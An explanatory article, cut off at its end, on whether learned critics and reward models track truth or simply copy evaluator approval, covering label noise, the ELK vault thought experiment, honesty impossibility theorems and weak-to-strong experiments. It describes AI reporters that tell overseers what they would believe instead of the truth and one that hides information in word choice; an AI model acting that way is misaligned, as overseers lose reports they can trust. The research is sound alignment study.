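# Do Learned Critics Predict Correctness or Evaluator Approval?

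## What a critic can learn from an evaluator's labels

A learned critic is a model, or part of a model, that scores work such as an essay, a proof, a computer program or a single factual claim. The score represents the work's quality, truth or chance of success. Developers of language models rely on critics because people cannot read everything a model writes during training. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several drafts, to flag doubtful statements, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

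A critic learns from the verdicts of an evaluator, which may be a paid annotator, a program that compares answers with a key, or another language model. Because evaluators make mistakes, the critic may learn to score work by its correctness even where the evaluator errs, which makes it a truth-tracking critic, or to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, errors included, which makes it an evaluation simulator. Evaluators are right most of the time, so the two usually give the same score, and a developer can use a critic for a long time without finding out which kind it is. The difference matters most when a model trains against the critic, because every wrong answer that wins approval then becomes more likely.

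### Four kinds of critic

A reward model takes in a prompt and a finished response and puts out one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard build: a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt x and chooses a over b, and the loss on that pair is

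−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 and has no term for correctness. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

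A value head works on unfinished text. It takes in the prompt and the answer so far, together called the state s, and puts out an estimate of the reward still to come:

V(s) = E[return | s],

where the return is the sum of future rewards. It learns by regression on the returns that the model's own attempts go on to earn, so its targets shift as the model changes. Suppose the only reward is a verdict at the end, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Then V(s) is the probability of approval, by definition, and it is the probability of being correct only if the verdict is never wrong. The outcome reward model is a close relative: at every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the answer will turn out correct. It learns from fixed labels, and "correct" means that some checker or dataset marked the answer so.

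A truthfulness probe estimates the probability that a statement is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines such a probe as a classifier that learns from labelled statements and uses only those internal states. The classifier can be very small. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted either a three-layer network or a single linear layer, which amounts to logistic regression, to the activations at each statement's last token.

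An LLM judge is a language model that is given grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and writes a verdict. It needs no further training, so its standards come from the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt. In a widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces, accuracy is one of six factors the judge must weigh, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. Some developers also fine-tune judges on human evaluations. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), those judges inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. When developers use a judge's verdicts to train a reward model, the judge becomes the evaluator.

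### The disagreement set

Each item has a ground truth t (1 if the work is correct, 0 if not), an evaluator's verdict h (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and a critic's score c. The values of t and h place the item in one of four cells.

| | Evaluator approves (h = 1) | Evaluator rejects (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct (t = 1)** | deserved approval | false rejection |
| **Work is incorrect (t = 0)** | false acceptance | deserved rejection |

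The disagreement set consists of the items where t and h differ, which are the false rejections and false acceptances. On all other items, a critic that outputs t and a critic that outputs h give identical scores, so adding more of those items cannot distinguish the two critics.

Overall accuracy does not show whether a critic tracks the truth or copies the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator mislabels 100 of 1,000 items, and a critic matches ground truth on 900. The critic could be a perfect copy of the evaluator, or it could track the truth but err at random on one item in ten. Scoring the disagreement set (the 100 mislabeled items) separately distinguishes the two. The copy is right on none of those items and all of the other 900, while the truth-tracker is right on about 90 and 810. A developer who can test only against the evaluator's labels would choose the copy over even a flawless truth-tracker,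 because the copy scores 100% on that test and the truth-tracker scores 90%.

Measuring approval and correctness on different items also leaves the question open. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the same critics on two sets of response pairs. One set had 16,038 pairs with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The other came from five benchmarks where a program can check which response is correct. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6% of the human votes and picked the correct response in 69% of the checked pairs. Frick and colleagues remark that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align", but because the votes and checks cover different items, the two percentages don't show what Athene-RM-70B does when voters prefer the incorrect response. To find out, an experimenter needs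 both labels on the same item, and therefore a more reliable way to judge correctness than the evaluator has. In practice, experimenters work in a field where they can check the answers, then find an evaluator who cannot, or make an evaluator less reliable by weakening or deliberately misleading them.

### A thousand items, a hundred wrong labels

What a critic learns from wrong labels depends heavily on where the errors fall. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, once the ground truth is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. Its examples of systematic errors include a checker that rejects correct answers in one particular format, one that accepts near misses, and one that accepts anything containing a certain keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies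 of automatic checkers, uses the same division and concludes that the structure of the errors affects the behavior of a model trained on them more than their rate does.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 items are correct and 500 are incorrect, and the evaluator mislabels 50 of each. The critic outputs a probability c that the evaluator approves an item. Its log loss on that item, measured in nats, is −ln c if the evaluator approves and −ln(1 − c) if it does not.

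Suppose the errors are random, with one chance in ten on every item. Nothing about an item indicates whether its label is wrong. The best available score is 0.9 for correct work and 0.1 for incorrect work, which costs 0.105 on each of the 900 good labels and 2.303 on each of the 100 bad ones:

(900 × 0.105 + 100 × 2.303) / 1,000 ≈ 0.325 nats per item.

No predictor can beat that on average. Raising the confidence to 0.99 makes the loss 0.470, and lowering it to 0.8 makes it 0.362. A large enough model could memorise these thousand labels, including the wrong ones, and reach zero loss on them, but that would not help on the next thousand. Random errors make the best predictor less confident, but it still ranks every correct item above every incorrect one.

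Now suppose all 100 errors fall on one recognisable type of item, because the evaluator believes a false rule about conditional probability. The evaluator rejects the 50 answers that apply the valid rule and approves the 50 that apply the false one. A critic that learns this pattern can predict every label with certainty, which brings its loss to zero, while a critic whose score depends on t alone still cannot get below 0.325. Training favours the lower loss, and the critic that reaches it is wrong about the correctness of all 100 items.

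In both cases the training loss is lowest at c = P(h = 1 | item), the probability of approval, because approval is the only target in the training objective. When the errors are random, ranking items by their probability of approval happens to give the same order as ranking them by correctness.

Most real errors lie somewhere between these extremes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a condition under which even predictable errors can be harmless. Suppose each item has its own chance of a flipped label, which is the same whether the item is correct or incorrect. If that chance is below one half for every item, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the clean ones, because the evaluator is still more likely to label each item rightly than wrongly. The table below keeps the number of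 errors at 100 and concentrates them in a smaller and smaller recognisable type of item.

| Items in the error-prone type | Chance of a wrong label within it | Lowest possible loss (nats per item) | Does the best predictor rank by truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (random errors) | 0.10 | 0.325 | yes |
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.168 | yes |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.095 | no |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | no |

The row with 250 items is unusual. The best predictor there has learned which items get unreliable verdicts from the evaluator, and it uses this to cut its loss by almost half, but it still gives correct work the higher score. Modelling the evaluator conflicts with tracking the truth only when the evaluator is wrong more often than right on some type of item that the critic can recognise.

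The theorem about classifiers assumes plenty of data and a critic flexible enough to represent the best answer. Every item in the table is plainly correct or incorrect. When correctness is itself probabilistic, Menon and colleagues need more assumptions to preserve the ranking, chiefly that labels are noisiest on borderline items. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases, but it does not cover an annotator who is confidently wrong about easy ones.

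Reward models rely on the same assumption, though less visibly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state assumptions that lead to the comparison loss. Every response has a true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The differences between those biases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whatever the responses are like, so the model treats all bias as random noise. Suppose instead that the annotators share a taste for a confident tone, worth 1.5 points, on top of their individual noise. A confident wrong answer with a utility of 0 then beats a hesitant correct answer with a utility of 1, and a perfectly fitted reward model scores them 1.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, but here the order is wrong, and hiring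 more annotators with the same taste does not correct it.

Real evaluators' errors are often far from random, so they may not be harmless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling error as a structured result of judgement and effort, and splits it into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the circumstances. Programs' errors are even more predictable. In one of the audits that Gupta and Joshi collect, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of a maths checker's failures on inputs it should have handled. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones. The theorem depends on whether the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some recognisable type, which these overall rates don't show.

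A critic might not copy such errors even if doing so would help it fit the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that a model will copy errors that are systematic and easy to learn. When the evaluator is a person, theorists call a model that does this a human simulator.

### Other reasons for a wrong score

A critic that gives a high score to a wrong answer the evaluator also approved may still have no model of the evaluator.

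A critic may be following a surface shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and stock phrases as the usual shortcuts in reward models. These features predict the training labels but aren't what the labels are meant to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models have given longer responses higher scores, regardless of content, from the first language-model applications until now, and that longer responses are over-represented among the ones annotators choose. If the disagreement set consists of long, confident, wrong answers, a critic that relies almost entirely on length will fail on it exactly as an evaluation simulator would.

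An experimenter can distinguish a critic that has learned the evaluator's judgment from one that counts words by changing an answer's length while holding its correctness and the evaluator's verdict fixed. Only the word-counter's score should change. Ordinary items also help, because the word-counter will undervalue short correct answers that the evaluator approved. But the distinction is not always clear. One study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* reduced the influence of length on reward models and found that their agreement with annotators fell, while failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Length was part of what the annotators wanted on those prompts, so a critic that used it had learned a small part of their preferences.

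A shortcut can also make a critic look better than it is. In the checked pairs of Frick and colleagues, a baseline that always favors the longer response picked the correct one 46% of the time on average, and only 31% of the time on short Python programs. A critic that simply preferred shorter responses would have done well on those programs and seemed to track correctness. Right scores on the disagreement set therefore need as much scrutiny as wrong ones.

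Wording can mislead truthfulness probes. Haller and colleagues rewrote statements with typos, inverted word order or a translation into French or Spanish, and trained fresh probes on the rewritten versions. The probes for one Llama model had ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time on simple statements in their original form. That figure dropped steadily as the text grew less like the model's pre-training data. A typo does not change what any evaluator believes about the capital of France, so a simulated evaluator is a poor explanation for the drop. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a related confound, which is that a truth probe may track how coherent or how likely a text is. People repeat popular misconceptions, which makes them likely text, so a probe that measures likelihood will score them as true. Its scores will then look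 just like those of a probe that simulates the people who believe the misconceptions.

The simplest explanation is that the critic cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Evaluators tend to err on hard items, and hard items are hard for critics too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The reward models that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 picked the correct answer to graduate-level science questions in 53% to 59% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Newer critics are stronger, but people now use them on harder work.

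A critic that merely guesses is right on about half of the disagreement set, while one that simulates the evaluator is right on almost none of it. Guessing therefore doesn't explain accuracy far below one half, but a shortcut, such as relying on length or tone, still could. To argue for simulation, an experimenter should show that the critic fails on the disagreement set but succeeds on equally difficult items where the evaluator was right, with length and tone matched between the two groups. A better test is to change the evaluator's mistake, retrain the critic, and check whether its scores change with it.

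### Matters of taste

All of this assumes that t exists. Lambert gives an example where it hardly does, in which a reader has to choose the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different language model. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this choice has no underlying fact that a vote could get wrong. Approval is then the target itself, the disagreement set is empty, and the developer should want an evaluation simulator.

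Even then, it matters whose approval counts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* distinguishes tasks with one global ground truth from tasks where each annotator has an individual one, and offers a statistical method to help decide which description better fits a dataset. Even when each annotator has an individual truth, they can still err by clicking the wrong button or by hurriedly making a choice they would not make on reflection. A critic trained on one group's taste can misjudge what another group likes.

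Most requests to a language model involve both matters of taste and matters of fact. Readers largely decide whether a history essay is well written, but not whether it gives the right date for a battle. A reward model gives one score to the whole essay. When annotators enjoy the prose and miss a wrong date, their approval is sound evidence about the writing, but they have wrongly accepted the history.

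## The diamond vault and two theorems on honest reporting

An annotator who misses a wrong date in a history essay could have looked it up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider cases where people have no way to check. In their thought experiment, people judge events from the feed of a camera that somebody may have tampered with. The model that predicts the feed may hold information that would show what actually happened. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where no person can check the report. If the question is whether a piece of work is correct, the reporting model is a learned critic.

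### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building in which an AI system operates many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would then record. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters rely almost entirely on the footage.

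Footage of a diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating. The vault can produce that footage by stopping a thief, but also by swapping in a fake diamond or putting a picture in front of the camera, and the search rates all three equally. Extra cameras would catch the cruder tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because a sophisticated enough plan could fool every sensor at once.

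But the predictor's computation has to distinguish these cases. It can't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft unless it represents the fake or the picture somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter, a second output that draws on the same computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it only on situations where people can be sure of the answer, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

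### Two reporters, one set of answers

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, representing what is there. The human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

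The direct translator is the reporter the developers want. It searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's reasoning on them, and outputs what the human would conclude.

| Situation | Diamond | Footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training answer |
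|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | there | diamond | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Clumsy theft | gone | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Theft behind a faked feed | gone | diamond | "no" | "yes" | none |

Both reporters have zero loss on the first two situations. Adding the third with a human label would make training favour the simulator, because the people watching would answer "yes".

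When two functions fit the data equally well, the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others, determines which one is learned. A bias toward simplicity favours the translator only while the translator's method of reading the predictor's variables, a kind of dictionary, is simpler than the whole model of human reasoning that the simulator has to contain. If the predictor works with molecules instead of solid objects, or with fields instead of molecules, finding the diamond in its variables takes more and more steps, so the dictionary grows while the human's reasoning stays the same size. Past some point the simulator is the simpler of the two, and nobody knows on which side of that point a real model would fall.

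Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, the operator might use number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is "gone", so training now penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer. This is a disagreement set with correct labels, and it rules out a simulation of that observer but not of a more careful person who checks all hundred flaws. A reporter that simulates the more careful person also fits the operator's labels, but it fails when the vault exploits some fact about transistors that no person understands.

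### A remedy and the reporter that defeats it

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter. Its *ELK prize results* list 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions from 197 proposals, and group most proposals by the counterexample that defeats them.

One group of entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for being sensitive to what is happening in the world. The footage can be identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator works from the footage, so it gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different answers. A bonus for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the footage is the same, should therefore favour the translator.

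The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose 100 different internal states of the predictor are consistent with the same footage, the diamond is gone in 20 of them, and a person watching would put the chance of a hidden theft at 20%. The direct translator answers "gone" in the 20 real thefts. The cheating reporter works out the human's 20%, then uses the numbers in the predictor's state as a random seed to choose 20 states in which to answer "gone". Its answers vary exactly as much as the translator's, so it gets the same bonus. On average it catches 4 of the thefts, misses 16 and raises 16 false alarms.

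The bonus was added to the ordinary training answers, and the cheating reporter matches those too, because the training set contains only cases where people are sure. If a person would put the chance of theft at 0% or 100%, every random draw gives the answer on the label.

Other entrants tried to reward only useful variation by having a separate AI use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, which is hard to do with random answers. But a reporter can encode information in its word choice and syntax, and the other AI can learn to read this code while the answers are still wrong when read normally.

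These counterexamples are consistent stories about what training could produce, but nobody had observed such a reporter. Most of the contest's counterexamples also assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. A method that fails this standard might still work on every model anyone builds. Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting the standard exists at perhaps 50%.

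### Honesty in a diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stories with definitions and proofs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a circle marks a cause, and an arrow into a square marks information the decision-maker has when deciding.

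One of their examples is an agent that predicts whether code is correct. In the diagram, the agent's answer D is a square, and the code's actual correctness Y and a human engineer's verdict E are circles. The reward U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise, so arrows run from D and E to U. There is no arrow from Y to U because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe, so correctness can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict. If the engineer can see whether the code is correct, E always equals Y. E differs from Y on adversarial code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

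The diagram also allows a precise distinction between truthfulness and honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, D = Y, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If a linesman wrongly reports a player offside and the referee repeats the call in good faith, the call is honest but untruthful. The same is true if the referee overrules a correct report because of a mistaken suspicion that the linesmen take bribes, but here the error comes from the referee's bad model of the world.

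Developers want honesty but can't reward it directly, because they can't reliably tell what the agent believes. *Two challenges for ELK* adds that a system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other internal representations. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if a very capable agent's observations determine the answer, its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers could then reward honesty by rewarding truthful answers, provided the evaluator can recognise the truth.

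### When the evaluator errs during training

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. For a yes-or-no question with a clear answer, this happens when the evaluator is wrong more than half the time, the same threshold as in the earlier table of a thousand items.

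Suppose the agent can recognise a certain timing bug, and the engineer passes 70% of the snippets that contain it. Answering "correct" on those snippets earns 0.7 on average, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.3. An agent that maximises reward therefore answers "correct", even though it has strong evidence that the code is broken. If the engineer passed only 40% of them, answering "incorrect" would earn 0.6 on average, so the honest answer would also maximise reward.

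The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward on every distribution of situations it might face. The proof is that the reward is highest when the answer matches the evaluator's probable verdict, so a robustly capable agent gives that answer, and on at least one question that answer differs from what the agent believes.

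An agent that answers "correct" on the timing bug and is honest about everything else still counts as an evaluation simulator, because the probable verdict matches the probable truth on every other question. The theorem does not measure how often such an agent misleads anyone.

### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on any training distribution but would err on some distribution outside training. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

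The proof compares two goals, answering with the truth and answering with the evaluator's verdict. On the training distributions the verdict is always true, so exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues the verdict is therefore optimal throughout training, but on the adversarial code it reports what the engineer would say. If the strategy might return any agent that is optimal in training, it might return this one.

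The theorem rules out a guarantee that a strategy will yield an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how likely the strategy is to yield a simulator instead. It is consistent with a strategy that yields an honest agent 999,999 times in a million, and with one that yields a simulator almost every time. Finding out which is closer to the truth for a given kind of model requires training such models and examining the results.

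### What the premises require

Theorem 5.1 relies heavily on the agent being optimal, and real critics are not. If the timing bug turns up in one snippet in a million, copying the engineer's mistake earns an extra 0.4 points of reward per million snippets. An optimal agent will copy the mistake however small the gain, but a network with limited data may never learn the pattern. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that a training method that already favours the honest reporter will still find it if labelling errors are rare enough. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn honest reporting, they expect error rates well below one in 10,000 to do no harm. The theorem has no such tolerance for rare errors. Burns and colleagues later measured how much of a supervisor's error an actual model copies.

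The proof also relies on optimality to show that the dishonest answer is not what the agent believes. For this, Friedl and colleagues use a result by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent that behaves near-optimally under a broad range of distributional shifts must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. A high score on the training distribution alone wouldn't establish that the agent has such a model. The result also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing but its reward. That assumption is a better fit for a critic that grades finished work than for one whose scores shape the next batch of work.

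Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on its premise of indifference, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A strategy is defined as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", training may output either. This describes the developers' ignorance, which could change if somebody learned which agent training tends to produce. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues make the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But feedback on behaviour guarantees only that the two agents tie on reward. The training algorithm, which their own definition includes in the strategy, may break the tie. "Impossibility" is too strong for the title, since ELK researchers set out to find a method that reliably breaks the tie.

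There is some reason to think that training does break ties. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained by gradient descent fit simpler functions earlier. It suggests that if a model already has a strong grasp of the intended behaviour, that behaviour may be the simplest fit to imperfect feedback. It adds that simple, systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user, can be an attractive fit too. A preference for simplicity could therefore break the tie in either direction.

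Their own method puts a description of the evaluator into the prompt. In one small experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Objecting to a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. The prompt stated the level of suggestibility, and at test time it described an evaluator with none, which the model had never seen in training. Models trained this way agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, against 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions, though three of the nine runs kept the original model's tendency to agree. The test was also only a modest step beyond training, because every training evaluator that gave less than 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer already gave more for objecting to it. The Alignment Research Center had considered a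 similar method and objected that the model might simply learn how the labels arise at each level of quality, and behave badly when asked for a level that the labelling process could never have produced.

Developers can use more than a reporter's behaviour. They can penalise it for the amount of computation it does or for the parts of the predictor it depends on, and a truthfulness probe takes its input directly from a model's activations. Christiano and colleagues concluded that some information beyond behaviour seems necessary, because many different reporters achieve a low loss and some of them fail on other inputs. They then found a counterexample to each penalty they tried. The simplest version of the theorem doesn't cover developers who have access to a model's internals, but that access has not yet provided a solution.

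*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what the labels are about. (Ward co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility paper.) The training data would record an engineer's verdict as "this engineer claimed that the code is correct", and the plain statement "the code is correct" would be a hidden fact whose probability the model has to infer. The model could then explain a false claim, perhaps by inferring that the engineer overlooked a bug, instead of imitating it. The paper proves that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is small, under assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are. This bound is compatible with Theorem 5.2, which rules out only certainty, but it covers serious harm and not honest mistakes. The paper also specifies what the relabelling must achieve without giving an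 algorithm for it, and the scheme depends on the model coming to interpret the plain statement as people do.

Friedl and colleagues set aside that last difficulty by assuming that the agent's model of the world and the true one contain the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. Christiano and colleagues treat the mismatch as central. In one of their examples, a person who believes that miasma causes flu asks an AI whether there was miasma at a party. The AI's model contains viruses but no variable called miasma, yet if ten guests fell ill, "yes" is arguably the best available answer. Assuming there is no mismatch makes the developers' task easier, so it does not weaken Theorem 5.2 as a warning, because simulation remains possible even when both sides share every concept. The assumption does limit the definition of honesty, which has no clear meaning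 for a question about something the agent's model lacks.

### A reporter that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the reporter's failure to how it learns to answer questions, not to a desire to please people, as the language of goals and rewards suggests. It first considers an AI that has no predictor and trains on questions people can answer, with flawless answers. Such an AI would more plausibly learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think, since predicting people requires the same reasoning plus an extra step. Yet it would fail on questions far beyond human ability, because its training never taught it how to answer them. Adding a predictor, which learns from sensor data instead of human labels, is meant to supply the missing knowledge. But translating from the predictor may be so complicated that the reporter instead learns to reason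 from the raw footage by itself. The faked feed would then fool it just as it would fool a person, whatever the reporter's aims.

This failure differs from the one in the proof of Theorem 5.2, where the bad agent has an accurate model of the world, in which the code is broken, but reports the engineer's verdict anyway. The self-reasoning reporter never learns the relevant fact. Rewarding it more strongly for honesty would help little, because it already gives its best guess.

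The post concedes that human biases in the labels make a model more likely to learn to predict what people think, and Theorem 5.1 applies in that case. Retraining on a different evaluator's mistakes should distinguish the two failures. If the new engineer catches timing bugs but overlooks memory leaks, a critic that simulates the evaluator will start passing memory leaks and flagging timing bugs. A critic that passed timing bugs because it could not recognise them will keep passing them, at least until the new labels teach it to recognise them.

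## Strong models trained on a weaker model's mistakes

Theorem 5.1 applies only to optimal agents. In December 2023 Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested real models by having a small language model label the training data for a much larger one. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can check every label.

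### Performance gap recovered

Each experiment takes three training runs. The experimenters fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label fresh examples. They fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. Then they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the score it could have reached with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

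PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a score on test items with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct, so the student was a learned critic on these tasks. They also used chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

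Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when they were only a little larger than their supervisors. On reward modelling, they recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%.

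The reward-modelling figure differs from the others because its "correct" labels are human preferences, so the ceiling is itself a model of human approval. A PGR of 10% means that the student, trained on a small model's imitation of human labellers, recovered little of what those labellers prefer. It doesn't show whether the student or the ceiling tracks correctness. Chess puzzles and science questions come much closer to testing that.

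The students may also have read human answers to similar questions during pre-training, which would make good answers unusually easy to bring out. In a small check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for a newer image model that had never trained on labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42, so the effect doesn't depend on a student having seen the answers.

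### Beating the supervisor while copying it

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A student is right on 90% of those and on 30% of the rest. Its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 72%.

The student is more accurate than its supervisor, but it still repeats 70% of the supervisor's mistakes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are wrong. They are both right on 63% of questions and both wrong on 21%, so they agree on 84%.

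A second student could reach the same accuracy by another route:

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right | 90% | 80% |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong | 30% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 84% | 70% |

The two students have the same performance gap recovered (PGR), though the first mostly reproduces the supervisor's errors and the second corrects slightly more than half of them. They differ in how often they agree with the supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, a student's agreement rate is higher than its accuracy exactly when it is wrong on more than half of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, because a right answer on those questions adds to accuracy and a wrong one adds to agreement.

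Students in the experiments often agreed with their supervisors, on every type of task and at every size. Agreement was frequently well above the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the number of wrong labels the student copies exceeds the number of right labels it rejects. The copying built up during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against correct labels often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, so it was learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising individual examples. Stopping training when this accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

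More data doesn't stop a strong student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited training data should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes a related point about regression, that an estimator trained on a biased supervisor's labels isn't consistent, meaning it doesn't converge on the truth as data accumulate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and also warns against training for too long on weak labels.

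Surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit those mistakes and trained on the same objective without early stopping. If capability alone led a critic to simulate its evaluator, larger students should have repeated more of the mistakes.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, offers an explanation based on prior probability. The supervisor's flawed rule fits all the labels, so they are better evidence for that rule than for the true one. But a pre-trained student starts out much closer to the true rule, and a short round of fine-tuning may not be enough to move it to the flawed one. On this account, the result depends on the flawed rule being unfamiliar to the student.

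Fine-tuning on the weak model's faulty labels even made correct answers easier to recover from the student's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's activations averaged 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier averaged 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, close to the 82% from full fine-tuning on correct labels. A student can therefore repeat its supervisor's mistakes in its output while its activations contain better information.

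### The confidence loss

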